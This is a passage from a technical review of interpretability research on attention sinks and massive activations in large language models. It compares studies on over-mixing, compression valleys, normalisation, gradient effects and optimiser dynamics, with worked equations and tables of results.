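Mutual reinforcement starts only if the model predicts better with a head dormant. Barbero and colleagues propose a reason this should be common in large models. Attention averages information from several tokens, and repeated averaging erases the differences between them. Suppose two tokens have values 1 and 0, and each layer replaces the second with the average of both. Its value becomes 0.5, then 0.75, and after ten layers it is within 0.1% of the first. Residual connections slow this "over-mixing", but Barbero and colleagues argue that deep models with long inputs still risk it, and that sinks limit it by keeping many heads dormant.

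To measure mixing, they ask how much token $j$'s final hidden state changes when token $i$'s initial one changes slightly. For a model with $L$ layers, they prove a bound of the form

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}} \bar a^{(L)}_{j k_{L-1}}\cdots \bar a^{(2)}_{k_2 k_1}\,\bar a^{(1)}_{k_1 i}.$$

Each term follows one path from token $i$ to token $j$, with one position per layer. The factor $\bar a_{ji}$ is the total attention from $j$ to $i$ over all heads, plus 1 if $i=j$ for the residual connection. $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. If a path moves between tokens twice, with a weight of 0.2 each time, those steps contribute a factor of 0.04. If a sink reduces both weights to 0.02, the factor falls to 0.0004. Larger models and longer inputs have more paths, so Barbero and colleagues expect stronger sinks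 in both.

The bound supports this argument less than it seems to. Each head's weights sum to one, so with $N$ heads the factors leading into any token sum to $N+1$, with or without a sink. Summed over all input tokens, the bound is always $(C(N+1))^L$. A sink therefore cannot lower the total and only moves sensitivity from other tokens to the sink token. That may still help, because a BOS marker is the same in every text and sensitivity to it does no harm. But the bound is only an upper limit, so a high value does not show that mixing would be excessive.

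To test this directly, Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare and tracked the effect through Gemma 7B. Without BOS, the change affected the other tokens' hidden states much more, and attention became more diffuse. This fits the over-mixing account, but deleting BOS can also damage a model in general. In smaller models that they trained with BOS always first, deleting it raised the loss from about 2.7 to more than 7.5. The wider spread in Gemma could result from similar damage.

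### Context length, model size and the first token

Barbero and colleagues tested the prediction about length by training models of about 120 million parameters on inputs of different lengths, each on five billion tokens. Models trained on 128-token inputs had practically no sinks, and sinks became much more common with longer inputs. This counts against the simplest softmax account, since a head's weights must sum to one at 128 tokens too. All the models reached similar losses, which Barbero and colleagues take as a further sign that sinks may be necessary for training capable models on long inputs. But to show necessity, they would need a long-input model that lacks sinks and performs worse, and they trained no such model.

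Sinks are also more common in larger models. Using a strict threshold of 0.8, Barbero and colleagues found them in 46% of the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, 73% of the 5,120 heads of the 70B model, and 78% of the 16,128 heads of the 405B model. The number of heads without a strong sink also grew, from about 550 in the smallest model to about 3,500 in the largest. Barbero and colleagues predicted that sinks would become more common, but there is another explanation. If larger models have more specialised heads, each of them will be relevant to fewer inputs and dormant more often, whether or not over-mixing is a danger.

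A third set of experiments varied what comes first in the context. Developers usually join several documents into one long training sequence. Ordinary causal masking lets a token attend to earlier documents in the sequence, while within-document masking restricts it to its own document. The table gives the first token's sink ratio and the validation loss for models trained on 30 billion tokens.

| Training | Test input | Sink ratio | Loss |
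|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, no BOS | Text | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| Causal, BOS always first | BOS and text | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Causal, BOS always first | Text | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Within-document, no BOS | Text | 28.23% | 2.67 |
| Within-document, BOS before each document | BOS and text | 83.33% | 2.67 |
| Within-document, BOS before each document | Text | 50.24% | 2.68 |
| Within-document, BOS always first | BOS and text | 90.56% | 2.67 |
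| Within-document, BOS always first | Text | 0.00% | 7.78 |

Models trained without BOS used whatever token came first as the sink, as Barbero and colleagues expected if position matters rather than the token itself. Models that always had BOS first came to depend on it. With within-document masking, models with the same loss of 2.67 had sink ratios ranging from 28% to 91%, so the losses do not suggest that more sinks are better. The sink ratio counts only sinks at the first position, so the model with the lowest ratio may have used other tokens as well. Even so, a model of this size evidently does not need most of its heads to attend to the first token.

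### Compressed middle layers

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, give sinks a role in how a model divides its work between layers. They connect sinks to a drop in the variety of hidden states in the middle layers, known as a compression valley. To measure it, they take the matrix whose rows are the hidden states of all tokens at one layer. Its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how strongly the matrix extends along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The entropy of the shares $p_j = \sigma_j^2/\sum_i \sigma_i^2$ is

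$$-\sum_j p_j \log p_j,$$

which is near zero when one direction dominates.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a single massive activation is enough to produce such a valley. Let $M$ now stand for the squared length of the first token's hidden state and $R$ for the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Then

$$p_1 \ge \frac{M}{M+R}.$$

The quantity $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest sum of squared projections of the rows onto any single direction. The first token's own direction gives a sum of at least $M$, so $\sigma_1^2 \ge M$. If the first token has length 3,000 and the other 999 each have length 10, one direction holds at least 98.9% of the total squared length.

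However, the other tokens need not have lost any information, since the bound would hold even if those 999 hidden states were all perpendicular to one another. Each block also normalises every token separately, so the first token's size does not make the others negligible. A low entropy may therefore reflect one enormous row and be only weak evidence that the text has been compressed.

In Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' mix-compress-refine account, tokens exchange information broadly in roughly the first fifth of the layers. Then a massive activation appears on BOS, sinks form, and mixing largely stops until about 85% of the way through the model. In the last layers, the other tokens' hidden states grow until BOS no longer dominates, and many heads attend to the current token or the one before it. They also report that sink strength in the middle layers varies with the prompt, which fits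 the idea that some heads are dormant only on some inputs.

The main evidence is that these changes coincide. In six models, layer-to-layer changes in the length of the BOS vector had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy and 0.58 with changes in the sink ratio one layer later. The theorem almost guarantees the first correlation, so the second is more informative, though it is noticeably weaker.

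Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also deleted what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to BOS in a trained model, Llama 3 8B. Entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the sink ratio in the affected layers fell from at least 85% to zero. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several stages, and the compression disappeared only when the researchers deleted every stage. In some models, sinks persisted without the compression. These ablations are good evidence that sinks and compression share a cause in Llama 3 8B, but the researchers measured the model's internal states and not its predictions, so the results do not show that the model benefits from either sinks or compression.

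The evidence that compression helps comes from comparing layers. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used hidden states for tasks such as classification and retrieval, performance peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the model, where compression is strongest. Next-token prediction kept improving up to the final layers. Compression plausibly helps classification, but the comparison does not show that it causes the improvement, because middle layers differ from the others in many ways.

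### How many heads can be removed

If sinks mark dormant heads, removing those heads should barely affect performance. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested this on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. For each input, they scored every head and set the output of those past a threshold to zero, so a head could be removed for one input and kept for the next. They then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

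When researchers chose which heads to remove by their attention to the first token, they could remove an average of 4.61% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. Using the best alternative score for each model raised the average to 12.18%. The most reliable score was the average length of a head's output relative to other heads in the same layer. On the commonsense benchmarks PIQA and WinoGrande, they could remove 21% and 14% of heads with the best alternative scores, compared with 10% and 7% with first-token attention.

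Part of this difference comes from where the sinks are. OLMo-2 models tend to have two sink tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B often uses the second token, so looking only at the first token misses many dormant heads. Looking for heads whose outputs have a small norm finds them wherever their attention goes.

All these figures are much lower than typical sink ratios. Barbero and colleagues found strong sinks in 46% of the heads of Llama 3.1 8B, but on MMLU Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove only 8.6% of that model's heads when they selected heads by first-token attention. The texts differed in length, with 64 tokens in Barbero and colleagues' test and around 3,000 in the MMLU prompts. Averaging over positions also makes some useful heads look dormant. The apostrophe head in Gemma attends to BOS at most positions, but removing it would also remove its large updates after apostrophes. A high sink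 ratio therefore does not mean that a model could do without most of its heads.

### Another way to do nothing

The functional view is compatible with much of the softmax view. A model can learn to keep heads dormant because this improves its predictions, and use a sink to do so because softmax makes that the easiest way. Ran-Milo's theorem is about the method, while preventing over-mixing is the reason to use it. The two views differ on what should happen when a head gets another way to output zero. If dormancy is all that matters, even as a defence against over-mixing, a gate that switches the head off should work just as well, and the sink should disappear without hurting the model. If the sink does something besides keeping the head dormant, removing it should hurt the model or cause the same computation to reappear elsewhere.

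In OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS models, each head has a sink logit, a learned number that adds to the softmax denominator but has no value vector, so the head can reduce its output without attending to any token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found sinks on BOS in the models' middle layers. They suggest that the models use BOS to add a constant vector to other tokens, which a sink logit cannot do. If this is right, a sink does more than keep heads dormant, but they did not test this hypothesis.

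*Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) reports that models with gated attention have much weaker sinks and no clear compression valley, and suggests that gates may reduce the need for a separate compression stage. If these models predict text as well as ordinary ones, then good prediction doesn't require a strong sink or a compression valley.

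## The view that massive activations are by-products of normalisation and optimisation

Massive activations need a separate explanation, because the small models that Guo and colleagues trained with plain gradient descent had sinks but hidden states of only moderate size. One view is that massive activations serve no purpose and result from how pre-norm models add and normalise vectors and how the optimiser adjusts weights. Researchers can now describe fairly exactly how a trained model produces a massive activation, but they disagree about why training makes it so large.

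### Creation and cancellation

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues number attention and feed-forward blocks in one sequence, so even-numbered blocks are feed-forward. In Llama 2 7B, block 4 adds extreme values to a few channels, and block 62 cancels them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. Other models follow the same pattern.

| Model | Number of blocks | Blocks that create | Blocks that cancel |
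|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

The blocks in between typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to these channels, so the values stay almost unchanged in the residual stream. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces massive activations mainly to the feed-forward block of one layer.

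Any intermediate block could in principle cancel the values sooner. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, propose that these blocks barely respond to the affected channels, which they call read-blindness. If $a_k$ is the column of a weight matrix that multiplies channel $k$, their score is

$$\frac{1}{1+\lVert a_k\rVert^2/\overline{\lVert a\rVert^2}},$$

where the bar denotes the average over all columns. An average channel scores 0.5, and a channel with no influence scores 1. In four models with up to 2.56 billion parameters, the massive channels scored 0.70 to 0.78 in the value matrices and 0.59 to 0.66 in the feed-forward input matrices. The matrices that write to the residual stream scored about 0.5, so they can still change these channels.

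"Blindness" is a strong word for this. A score of 0.75 means that the channel's squared weight is a third of the average, and each channel's reported score is its highest across layers. These few channels also hold nearly all of the token's input after normalisation. The key matrices scored only 0.53 to 0.59, which makes sense if the sink depends on keys that these channels produce.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also retrained a 1.28-billion-parameter model with value matrices constrained to respond equally to all channels. The largest activation fell only from 2,270 to about 2,100, and the query and feed-forward matrices still responded weakly to the massive channels. When they instead fixed the feed-forward input matrices at random orthogonal values, the largest activation fell to 681 and perplexity improved from 14.21 to 13.67. No single matrix therefore has to respond weakly for massive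 activations to persist, and this model predicted well without activations in the thousands.

### The quadratic amplifier

The feed-forward block can create such large values in one step because it multiplies two functions of the same input. Let $w_i$ and $u_i$ be the $i$-th rows of $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{up}}$, let $c_{ki}$ be the entries of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$, and let $\tilde h$ be the normalised input. For tokens that develop massive activations, Sun and colleagues found that SiLU changes its input very little. This happens when the inputs that matter are large and positive, since $\mathrm{SiLU}(5)$, for example, is 4.97. Replacing $\mathrm{SiLU}(x)$ with $x$ gives

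$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \sum_i c_{ki}\,(w_i\cdot\tilde h)(u_i\cdot\tilde h) = \tilde h^\top U_k\,\tilde h, \qquad U_k=\sum_i c_{ki}\,w_i u_i^\top.$$

Only the symmetric part $S_k = \tfrac12(U_k+U_k^\top)$ affects the result. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular unit eigenvectors $s_m$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_m$, so the output is a weighted sum of squares:

$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \sum_m \lambda_m\,(s_m\cdot\tilde h)^2.$$

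In the massive channels, one eigenvalue $\lambda_\star$ is orders of magnitude larger than the others, and its term is practically the whole sum. RMSNorm gives $\tilde h$ a length of $\sqrt d$ if the following matrices absorb its gain. With $\theta$ as the angle between $\tilde h$ and $s_\star$, this leaves

$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_\star\,(s_\star\cdot\tilde h)^2 = \lambda_\star\, d\cos^2\theta.$$

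The last line of the preprint's derivation gives $\lambda_\star\sqrt d\cos\theta$, which omits the square. With $d = 4{,}096$, $\lambda_\star = 1$ and a cosine of 0.8, the output is 2,621, but the printed formula gives 51. For an input in a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, so the output averages 1.

The amplification comes from a few unusually large entries in $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ for the massive channels, and from the corresponding gate and up rows, which are nearly parallel. If two rows are parallel, the product of their outputs is a multiple of a square and cannot change sign. Sun and colleagues also report that all the massive channels of Llama 2 7B have nearly the same $s_\star$, so an input along that direction triggers all of them together, in proportions that the eigenvalues determine.

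Mukhopadhyay and colleagues dispute that massive channels share a direction. In their 1.28-billion-parameter model, the directions for different massive channels had a typical cosine similarity of 0.53, barely above the 0.46 for other channels. But this figure averages over all layers, whereas Sun and colleagues' claim is about the few blocks that create or cancel the activations. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also counted a channel as massive if it ever exceeded five times the median, far looser than the usual threshold of 1,000 times. Their results do confirm that each massive channel has a single, unusually strong dominant direction.

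Mao and colleagues describe the trigger more simply. In the models they examined, massive activations appear once one particular channel of the feed-forward block's input passes a threshold. The two descriptions are compatible if $s_\star$ lies mostly along that channel.

Massive activations do not require a multiplying feed-forward block, however. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with different blocks in its place. The largest activation was 3,818 with SwiGLU (the Llama design above), 3,369 with an older two-layer design, 688 with a single linear layer, and 637 with attention blocks alone. In the last two models, the values built up over several layers. The multiplying block makes massive activations larger and more sudden, but they arise in training for some other reason.

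### Why almost any first token triggers it

Almost any word develops massive activations at the start of a text, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the causal mask. Because the first token attends only to itself, an attention block multiplies that token's normalised hidden state by one fixed matrix, the sum over heads of the combined value and output maps. Training can shape this matrix so that its output points along $s_\star$. A later token instead receives a mixture of many tokens' values.

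A fixed matrix still maps different words to different vectors, so the words must share some component that the matrix can turn towards $s_\star$. The exceptions, mostly rare characters, fit this explanation because their embeddings (their input vectors) stayed close to their starting values. Full stops and line breaks reach a similar state differently. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to RMSNorm's gain vector and are unusually long after normalisation, and early heads then make these tokens attend mostly to themselves.

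Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested whether the mask or the position encoding makes the first token special. RoPE, the usual encoding, rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Kiya and colleagues gave the first token's key a random later position. In a separate experiment, they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself in every layer, as the first token must. The table gives sink ratios for 64-token texts without a BOS marker.

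| Model | First token | First token, random position | 16th token | 16th token, attending only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.1% | 92.7% | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.2% | 91.3% | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 81.7% | 79.3% | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 73.4% | 75.5% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.4% | 15.3% | 3.7% | 15.1% |

The 16th token also developed massive activations in all five models, though only weakly in Mistral. Forcing this token to attend to itself in just the first three layers produced at least 90% of the effect on its sink ratio, which is consistent with early blocks creating massive activations.

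The same team then tested whether a token can receive its own value unmixed without attending only to itself. In a text that repeats one token, all the values are identical, so every token receives its own value however it distributes its attention. In Llama-3.2-3B, massive activations appeared at every position of such a text. When the team inserted a different token, the massive activations largely disappeared from the positions after it. The effect was weaker and less consistent in Mistral and Pythia.

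These experiments are good evidence about what triggers massive activations in a trained model, but they don't show why training produced those triggers. They also don't fully rule out a role for RoPE, since Kiya and colleagues changed only the first key's position, not the queries'. A causal mask isn't necessary for massive activations in general, because the image encoders CLIP and DINOv2 have them without one.

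### What normalisation does to the token

RMSNorm turns these tokens into almost the same vector. Take two tokens with hidden states (1, 0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, −3, 1), which are nearly perpendicular. A feed-forward block adds (1000, −500, 0, 0) to the first and (1200, −600, 0, 0) to the second. The root mean squares of the sums are 559.5 and 670.6, and dividing by them gives

$$(1.789,\,-0.894,\,0.002,\,0.004)\quad\text{and}\quad(1.789,\,-0.893,\,-0.004,\,0.001).$$

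The two tokens now barely differ, so a head's key matrix produces practically the same key from either. That key is a fixed combination of the weights for the first two channels. Sun and colleagues found that such keys usually occupy only one or two dimensions. In heads with a sink, this is the key that lies close to other tokens' queries.

A stable key does not require activations in the thousands. In a vector of 4,096 channels with ordinary entries around 0.2, a single activation of 100 accounts for 98% of the squared length. Raising it to 2,600 increases that share to 99.998%, which makes almost no difference to the next block. Changing the normalisation can also remove massive activations while leaving sinks in place. The need for a stable key may therefore explain why the token's hidden state needs a consistent direction, but not why its length grows so large.

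### Massive activations as gradient regulators

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in backpropagation, the stage of training that runs from the loss back through the layers to work out how each weight should change. At every step it computes a gradient, which says how the loss would respond to a small change in each number. A head's output at position $t$ is $o_t=\sum_s a_{ts}v_s$. If $\nabla_x$ denotes the gradient with respect to $x$, the contribution through this head is

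$$\nabla_{v_s}=\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\,\nabla_{o_t}.$$

Gradients flow back to a token's value through the same attention weights that carry the value forward, so a sink token collects gradients from all the tokens that attend to it. If 1,000 tokens each give it a weight of 0.8, the total is 800 times a single gradient when the gradients all point in the same direction and about 25 times when their directions are unrelated. Chen and colleagues call this concentration a gradient sink. In their own models and in pretrained Qwen, Llama and GLM models, the gradient at the first token's attention input was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

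RMSNorm reduces the gradient as it passes further back. Multiplying a hidden state by ten leaves its normalised version unchanged, so a small change to the larger vector has only a tenth of the effect. For $y=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$ with gains $g_j$, Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\lVert\nabla_x\rVert \le \frac{\max_j |g_j|}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\,\lVert\nabla_y\rVert.$$

Two activations of 2,600 and −1,500 raise the root mean square of an otherwise ordinary 4,096-channel vector from 0.2 to about 47, which lowers this bound by a factor of about 235. Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations protect the residual stream from the gradients that sinks concentrate. They found that the most amplified gradients shrank the most, and that the total gradient in the residual stream changed little from layer to layer.

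To test this, they trained models with V-scale, which multiplies each value vector by

$$\phi(r)=\frac{r}{r+C},\qquad r=\lVert v\rVert^2,$$

where $C$ is a learned number for each head. Long values pass almost unchanged, but short ones, such as those of sink tokens, shrink along with their gradients. If $r=C/9$, for example, the value shrinks to a tenth of its length. A gradient perpendicular to the value shrinks by the same factor, and one along it falls to 28%.

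In a 0.3-billion-parameter model, V-scale reduced the first token's median gradient ratio from 40.3 to 5.6. The sinks stayed about as strong, but the norm of the first token's hidden state became much smaller. Because V-scale also changes the values, Chen and colleagues trained a control that altered only the gradients, and it reduced the massive activations in much the same way. At 1 billion parameters, V-scale performed about as well as the ordinary model on standard tests, and accuracy at retrieving one of several facts from a 2,048-token text rose from 65.0% to 71.6%.

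The control is the best evidence that gradients through the values contribute to massive activations, but it doesn't prove that their function is to reduce those gradients. The altered gradients also train the value matrices, so the smaller hidden states could result indirectly from different values. More basically, training lowers the loss and does not directly reward small gradients. The account therefore needs a reason why concentrated gradients should make the hidden state grow, which the bound does not provide.

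In some of Sun and colleagues' training runs, the sizes of sinks and massive activations also changed in opposite directions. Training a model only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 reduced its sink ratio from 46% to 13% but raised its largest activation from 3,818 to 38,470. Doubling the training data raised the sink ratio to 63% and halved the largest activation. This is not a direct refutation, because sink ratios do not measure gradients. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a closer comparison, in which an end-of-sequence marker was inserted later in the text. The strongest sink usually moved to the marker, but gradients through the first token's value remained amplified by a factor of 24 to 29. Something besides a strong sink evidently also concentrates gradients on the first token.

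### Growth and weight decay

Massive activations are absent when training begins. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median throughout the training of nine Pythia models. In the middle layers, the ratio rose roughly logarithmically until training ended. In the first and last few layers, it rose quickly, peaked and then declined. One curve with five adjustable parameters per layer fitted both patterns closely, but the researchers chose its form to match the data and had no theory for it. The ratio can also rise while the largest activation is shrinking, if the median shrinks faster.

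McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, looked for what stops the growth, focusing on weight decay, a standard part of training that slightly shrinks every weight at each step. They continued training a 51-million-parameter model from a checkpoint near the peak, with and without weight decay. The sink token's median activation kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% at the usual declining one. Across several strengths $\omega$ of weight decay, the peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to $\omega^{-1/2}$, so four times as much weight decay roughly halved it.

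The study's results indicate that weight decay opposes the growth and determines where it stops, although the subtitle mentions "weight-decay-driven growth". This is consistent with Sun and colleagues' results in larger models, where training without weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, with slightly worse perplexity and fewer sinks. Much of the size of a massive activation can therefore depend on a training setting and bring the model no apparent benefit.

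The force that sustains massive activations against weight decay comes largely from the optimiser. AdamW, which combines Adam with weight decay, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's usual size, so a small but persistent gradient can have a large effect. In Pythia, McClendon and colleagues found that the raw gradients were about 100 times too weak to sustain the massive channels against weight decay, but AdamW's rescaled updates were strong enough. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues simulated the next AdamW step in a trained model and found that it would enlarge the massive activations. Most of the push came from AdamW's stored averages of past gradients, and little from the current batch of text.

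Such growth can occur without any benefit to the model. When normalisation removes the effect of a weight vector's length, gradients are perpendicular to the vector, and by Pythagoras' theorem a perpendicular step always makes it longer. If steps have constant size, the length grows with the square root of time until weight decay balances the growth, and it settles at a value proportional to $\omega^{-1/2}$. McClendon and colleagues found both relations in the 51-million-parameter model. But normalisation only partly removes the effect of length for the weights that produce massive activations, and in Pythia the updates also had a component along the weights, so geometry is unlikely to explain all of the growth.

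### Why only a few channels

A hidden state can have a large norm without containing any massive activations. In a 4,096-channel vector, a single activation of 2,600 gives the same norm as activations of about 41 in every channel, none of which would count as massive. The two are almost interchangeable in this architecture, because rotating all hidden states in the same way and adjusting the weight matrices to match would leave the model's function unchanged, apart from small complications such as RMSNorm's gains.

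Adam treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions because it rescales each coordinate separately. Its first step has nearly the same size in every coordinate with a non-zero gradient. A gradient of (1, 0) gives a step in the direction (1, 0), while the same gradient rotated by 45 degrees, (0.71, 0.71), gives a step in the direction (1, 1). The second step is 41% longer, whereas plain gradient descent would take steps of equal length. McClendon and colleagues report that in 2023 Elhage, Lasenby and Olah ruled out layer normalisation and limited numerical precision as reasons why large values line up with individual channels, and attributed the alignment to Adam. Kaul and colleagues made a related case against adaptive optimisers in 2024 and proposed a variant called OrthoAdam.

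Which channels carry the massive activations appears to be accidental. McClendon and colleagues compared three Pythia-410M models that differed only in their random seeds, and the models had none of their three largest channels in common. In the main model, the channels that ended up largest were already the largest after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, their share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% to 99%. McClendon and colleagues could not explain why these channels stayed large when others that had once been nearly as large did not.

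Gradient damping does not require the vector's length to be concentrated in a few channels. When McClendon and colleagues deleted large channels one at a time from the 51-million-parameter model, the gradient changed in inverse proportion to the root mean square of the whole vector, whichever channel they deleted. Neither Adam nor gradient damping therefore explains both features of massive activations. Adam may explain why the large values occupy a few channels, and gradient damping may explain why the vector is long.

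### A use or a by-product

If massive activations regulate gradients, a model that loses them without a substitute should train less stably or perform worse. If they are by-products, the model should train and perform just as well without them. V-scale cannot distinguish these views because it supplies a substitute. Changes to normalisation have the same problem, since they also alter how gradients pass back through the model.

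McClendon and colleagues came closer to a direct test by changing the massive activation during training. When they deleted it, further training rebuilt it. When they doubled it during the phase of decline, training shrank it again, even without weight decay, which is hard to explain if only growth and weight decay determine its size. When they instead enlarged the 16 largest channels together, raising the root mean square by the same amount, training removed 71% of the excess, compared with 73% for the doubled activation. Training therefore seems to keep the overall length of the token's vector within a range. But the experiments used only a 51-million-parameter model and did not identify what the model would lose outside that range.

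*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested a different by-product explanation, that massive activations appear because the residual stream has to hold both intermediate work and the final answer. It gave models with 160 million and 290 million parameters a protected channel used only for the answer. Massive activations still appeared in that channel, in a fixed dimension at the first token, and the models reached the same loss as ordinary ones. This is evidence against the residual stream's dual role as the cause, but normalisation and the optimiser remain possible causes.

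Results from models that mix linear and softmax attention suggest that massive activations have a use in the forward computation. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines models in which most layers use linear attention, which omits softmax and takes less compute. When softmax layers were rare, massive activations appeared as separate spikes just before each of them. As softmax layers became more common, the spikes merged into the familiar plateau. In the example sentence, massive activations occurred only at sink tokens. The spikes' position just before softmax layers is easier to explain if massive activations help those layers form sinks than if they are merely left over from training, although gradients from the same layers could also produce this pattern.

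## Whether attention sinks depend on massive activations

In language models, massive activations and attention sinks usually occur at the same token. The usual explanation is that normalisation turns a hidden state dominated by massive activations into a nearly constant vector, whose key matches many queries. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues treat the first token's extreme norm as the source of both sinks and compression. If sinks depend on massive activations, then whatever makes sinks useful also explains why models have massive activations. But if each can occur without the other, they may need separate explanations.

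### Sinks without massive activations

For *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, changing one part of the design or training at a time. They counted a head as having a sink if any token in the first half of a 64-token text received more than 0.3 of the head's attention on average. This measure still detects a sink that has moved from the first token to a later one, such as the fifth.

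Three of the models changed the normalisation. Sandwich normalisation rescales each block's output as well as its input:

$$H_{i+1} = H_i + \mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i))\big).$$

With 4,096 channels, this limits each entry of a block's output to 64 before the learned gain, so a single block can no longer add thousands to a channel. A second model kept the output normalisation but normalised only queries and keys on the input side. The third replaced normalisation with DynamicTanh, which squashes each entry separately:

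$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)_j = g_j\tanh(\alpha x_j) + b_j.$$

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, query-key variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The largest activation fell by a factor of 7 to 41, while sinks stayed about as common or became more common, and perplexity improved slightly. The query-key variant is the clearest case, because its largest activation was below the usual threshold of 100. The other two variants had largest activations above 100, and Sun and colleagues do not give their ratios to the median, so these models may still have had massive activations by the usual definition.

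DynamicTanh is a useful test because it prevents the usual mechanism from working. In a 4,096-channel vector with activations of 2,600 and −1,500 and ordinary entries around 0.2, the two large channels hold practically all of the squared length after RMSNorm. DynamicTanh with $\alpha = 0.5$ instead turns the large entries into 1 and −1 and the ordinary ones into about 0.1. Because there are 4,094 ordinary entries, the two large channels then hold less than 5% of the squared length. Massive activations therefore cannot give the first token a constant key in this model, yet it is still a sink. Sun and colleagues attribute this to "alternative strategies", which they do not identify.

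They also conclude from the query-key variant that massive activations exist mainly to influence queries and keys. But if only queries and keys are normalised, the value matrices and feed-forward blocks receive the raw hidden state, and an activation in the thousands would dominate everything they compute. This model may lack massive activations because they would disrupt these computations, rather than because queries and keys no longer need them.

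The feed-forward comparison also shows that sinks can form without very large activations. The two models whose largest activations stayed below 700 had more sinks than the baseline. The model made only of attention blocks had a sink ratio of 73.9%, the highest in the study, and the one with single linear layers had 58.9%. Both models predicted text worse than the baseline, with perplexities of 10.8 and 12.5 respectively.

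Chen and colleagues' test of V-scale adds a different kind of evidence because V-scale changes the value vectors but keeps pre-norm RMSNorm. It shows that attention sinks can occur with much smaller activations even in the architecture that normally produces massive ones.

### How much one training run can show

Sun and colleagues report a single result for each configuration and mention no repeated runs or error bars. This matters because McClendon and colleagues found that the random seed alone can change how many channels carry massive activations, which layer they first appear in, and where the sink is. Sun and colleagues also state in the text that they trained on 100 billion tokens, but the settings they list, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, come to 10 billion.

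There are no repeated runs, so the best available guide to the variation is how much the results change when only the training settings do. Across the learning rates, optimiser settings and amounts of data that Sun and colleagues tried, the sink ratio ranged from 18.6% to 63.3%, and the largest activation from 1,447 to 12,275. The 1.3-point difference in sink ratio between sandwich normalisation and the baseline therefore means little, and even DynamicTanh's 61.0% may not reflect a real increase. The drops in the largest activation, to between 92 and 520, are well below its range.

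Better-trained models tend to have more attention sinks. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.000075 to 0.0006 improved perplexity from 11.8 to 10.0 and raised the sink ratio from 18.6% to 51.5%. Doubling the learning rate again made perplexity slightly worse and reduced the sink ratio to 39.2%. The model trained on twice as much data had the best perplexity, 9.5, and the highest sink ratio in this group. Gu and colleagues had similarly found that sinks emerge only after effective optimisation on enough data. The relationship isn't strict, since keeping the learning rate constant after warm-up gave a higher sink ratio than the baseline (56.8%) but a worse perplexity (10.7).

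A change to the architecture can therefore reduce sinks by making the model train badly, so a fair comparison needs models that predict about equally well. The normalisation experiments meet this condition. Massive activations are a poorer guide to training quality than sinks are. The largest activation was 1,848 in the best model of this group and 1,447 in the worst.

### The size of the attention heads

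Sinks depend strongly on the head dimension, which is the number of components in a head's query and key vectors. Each model below has the same number of heads per layer.

| Head dimension | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1% | 291 | 11.3 |
| 16 | 9.8% | 315 | 10.8 |
| 32 | 27.9% | 829 | 10.5 |
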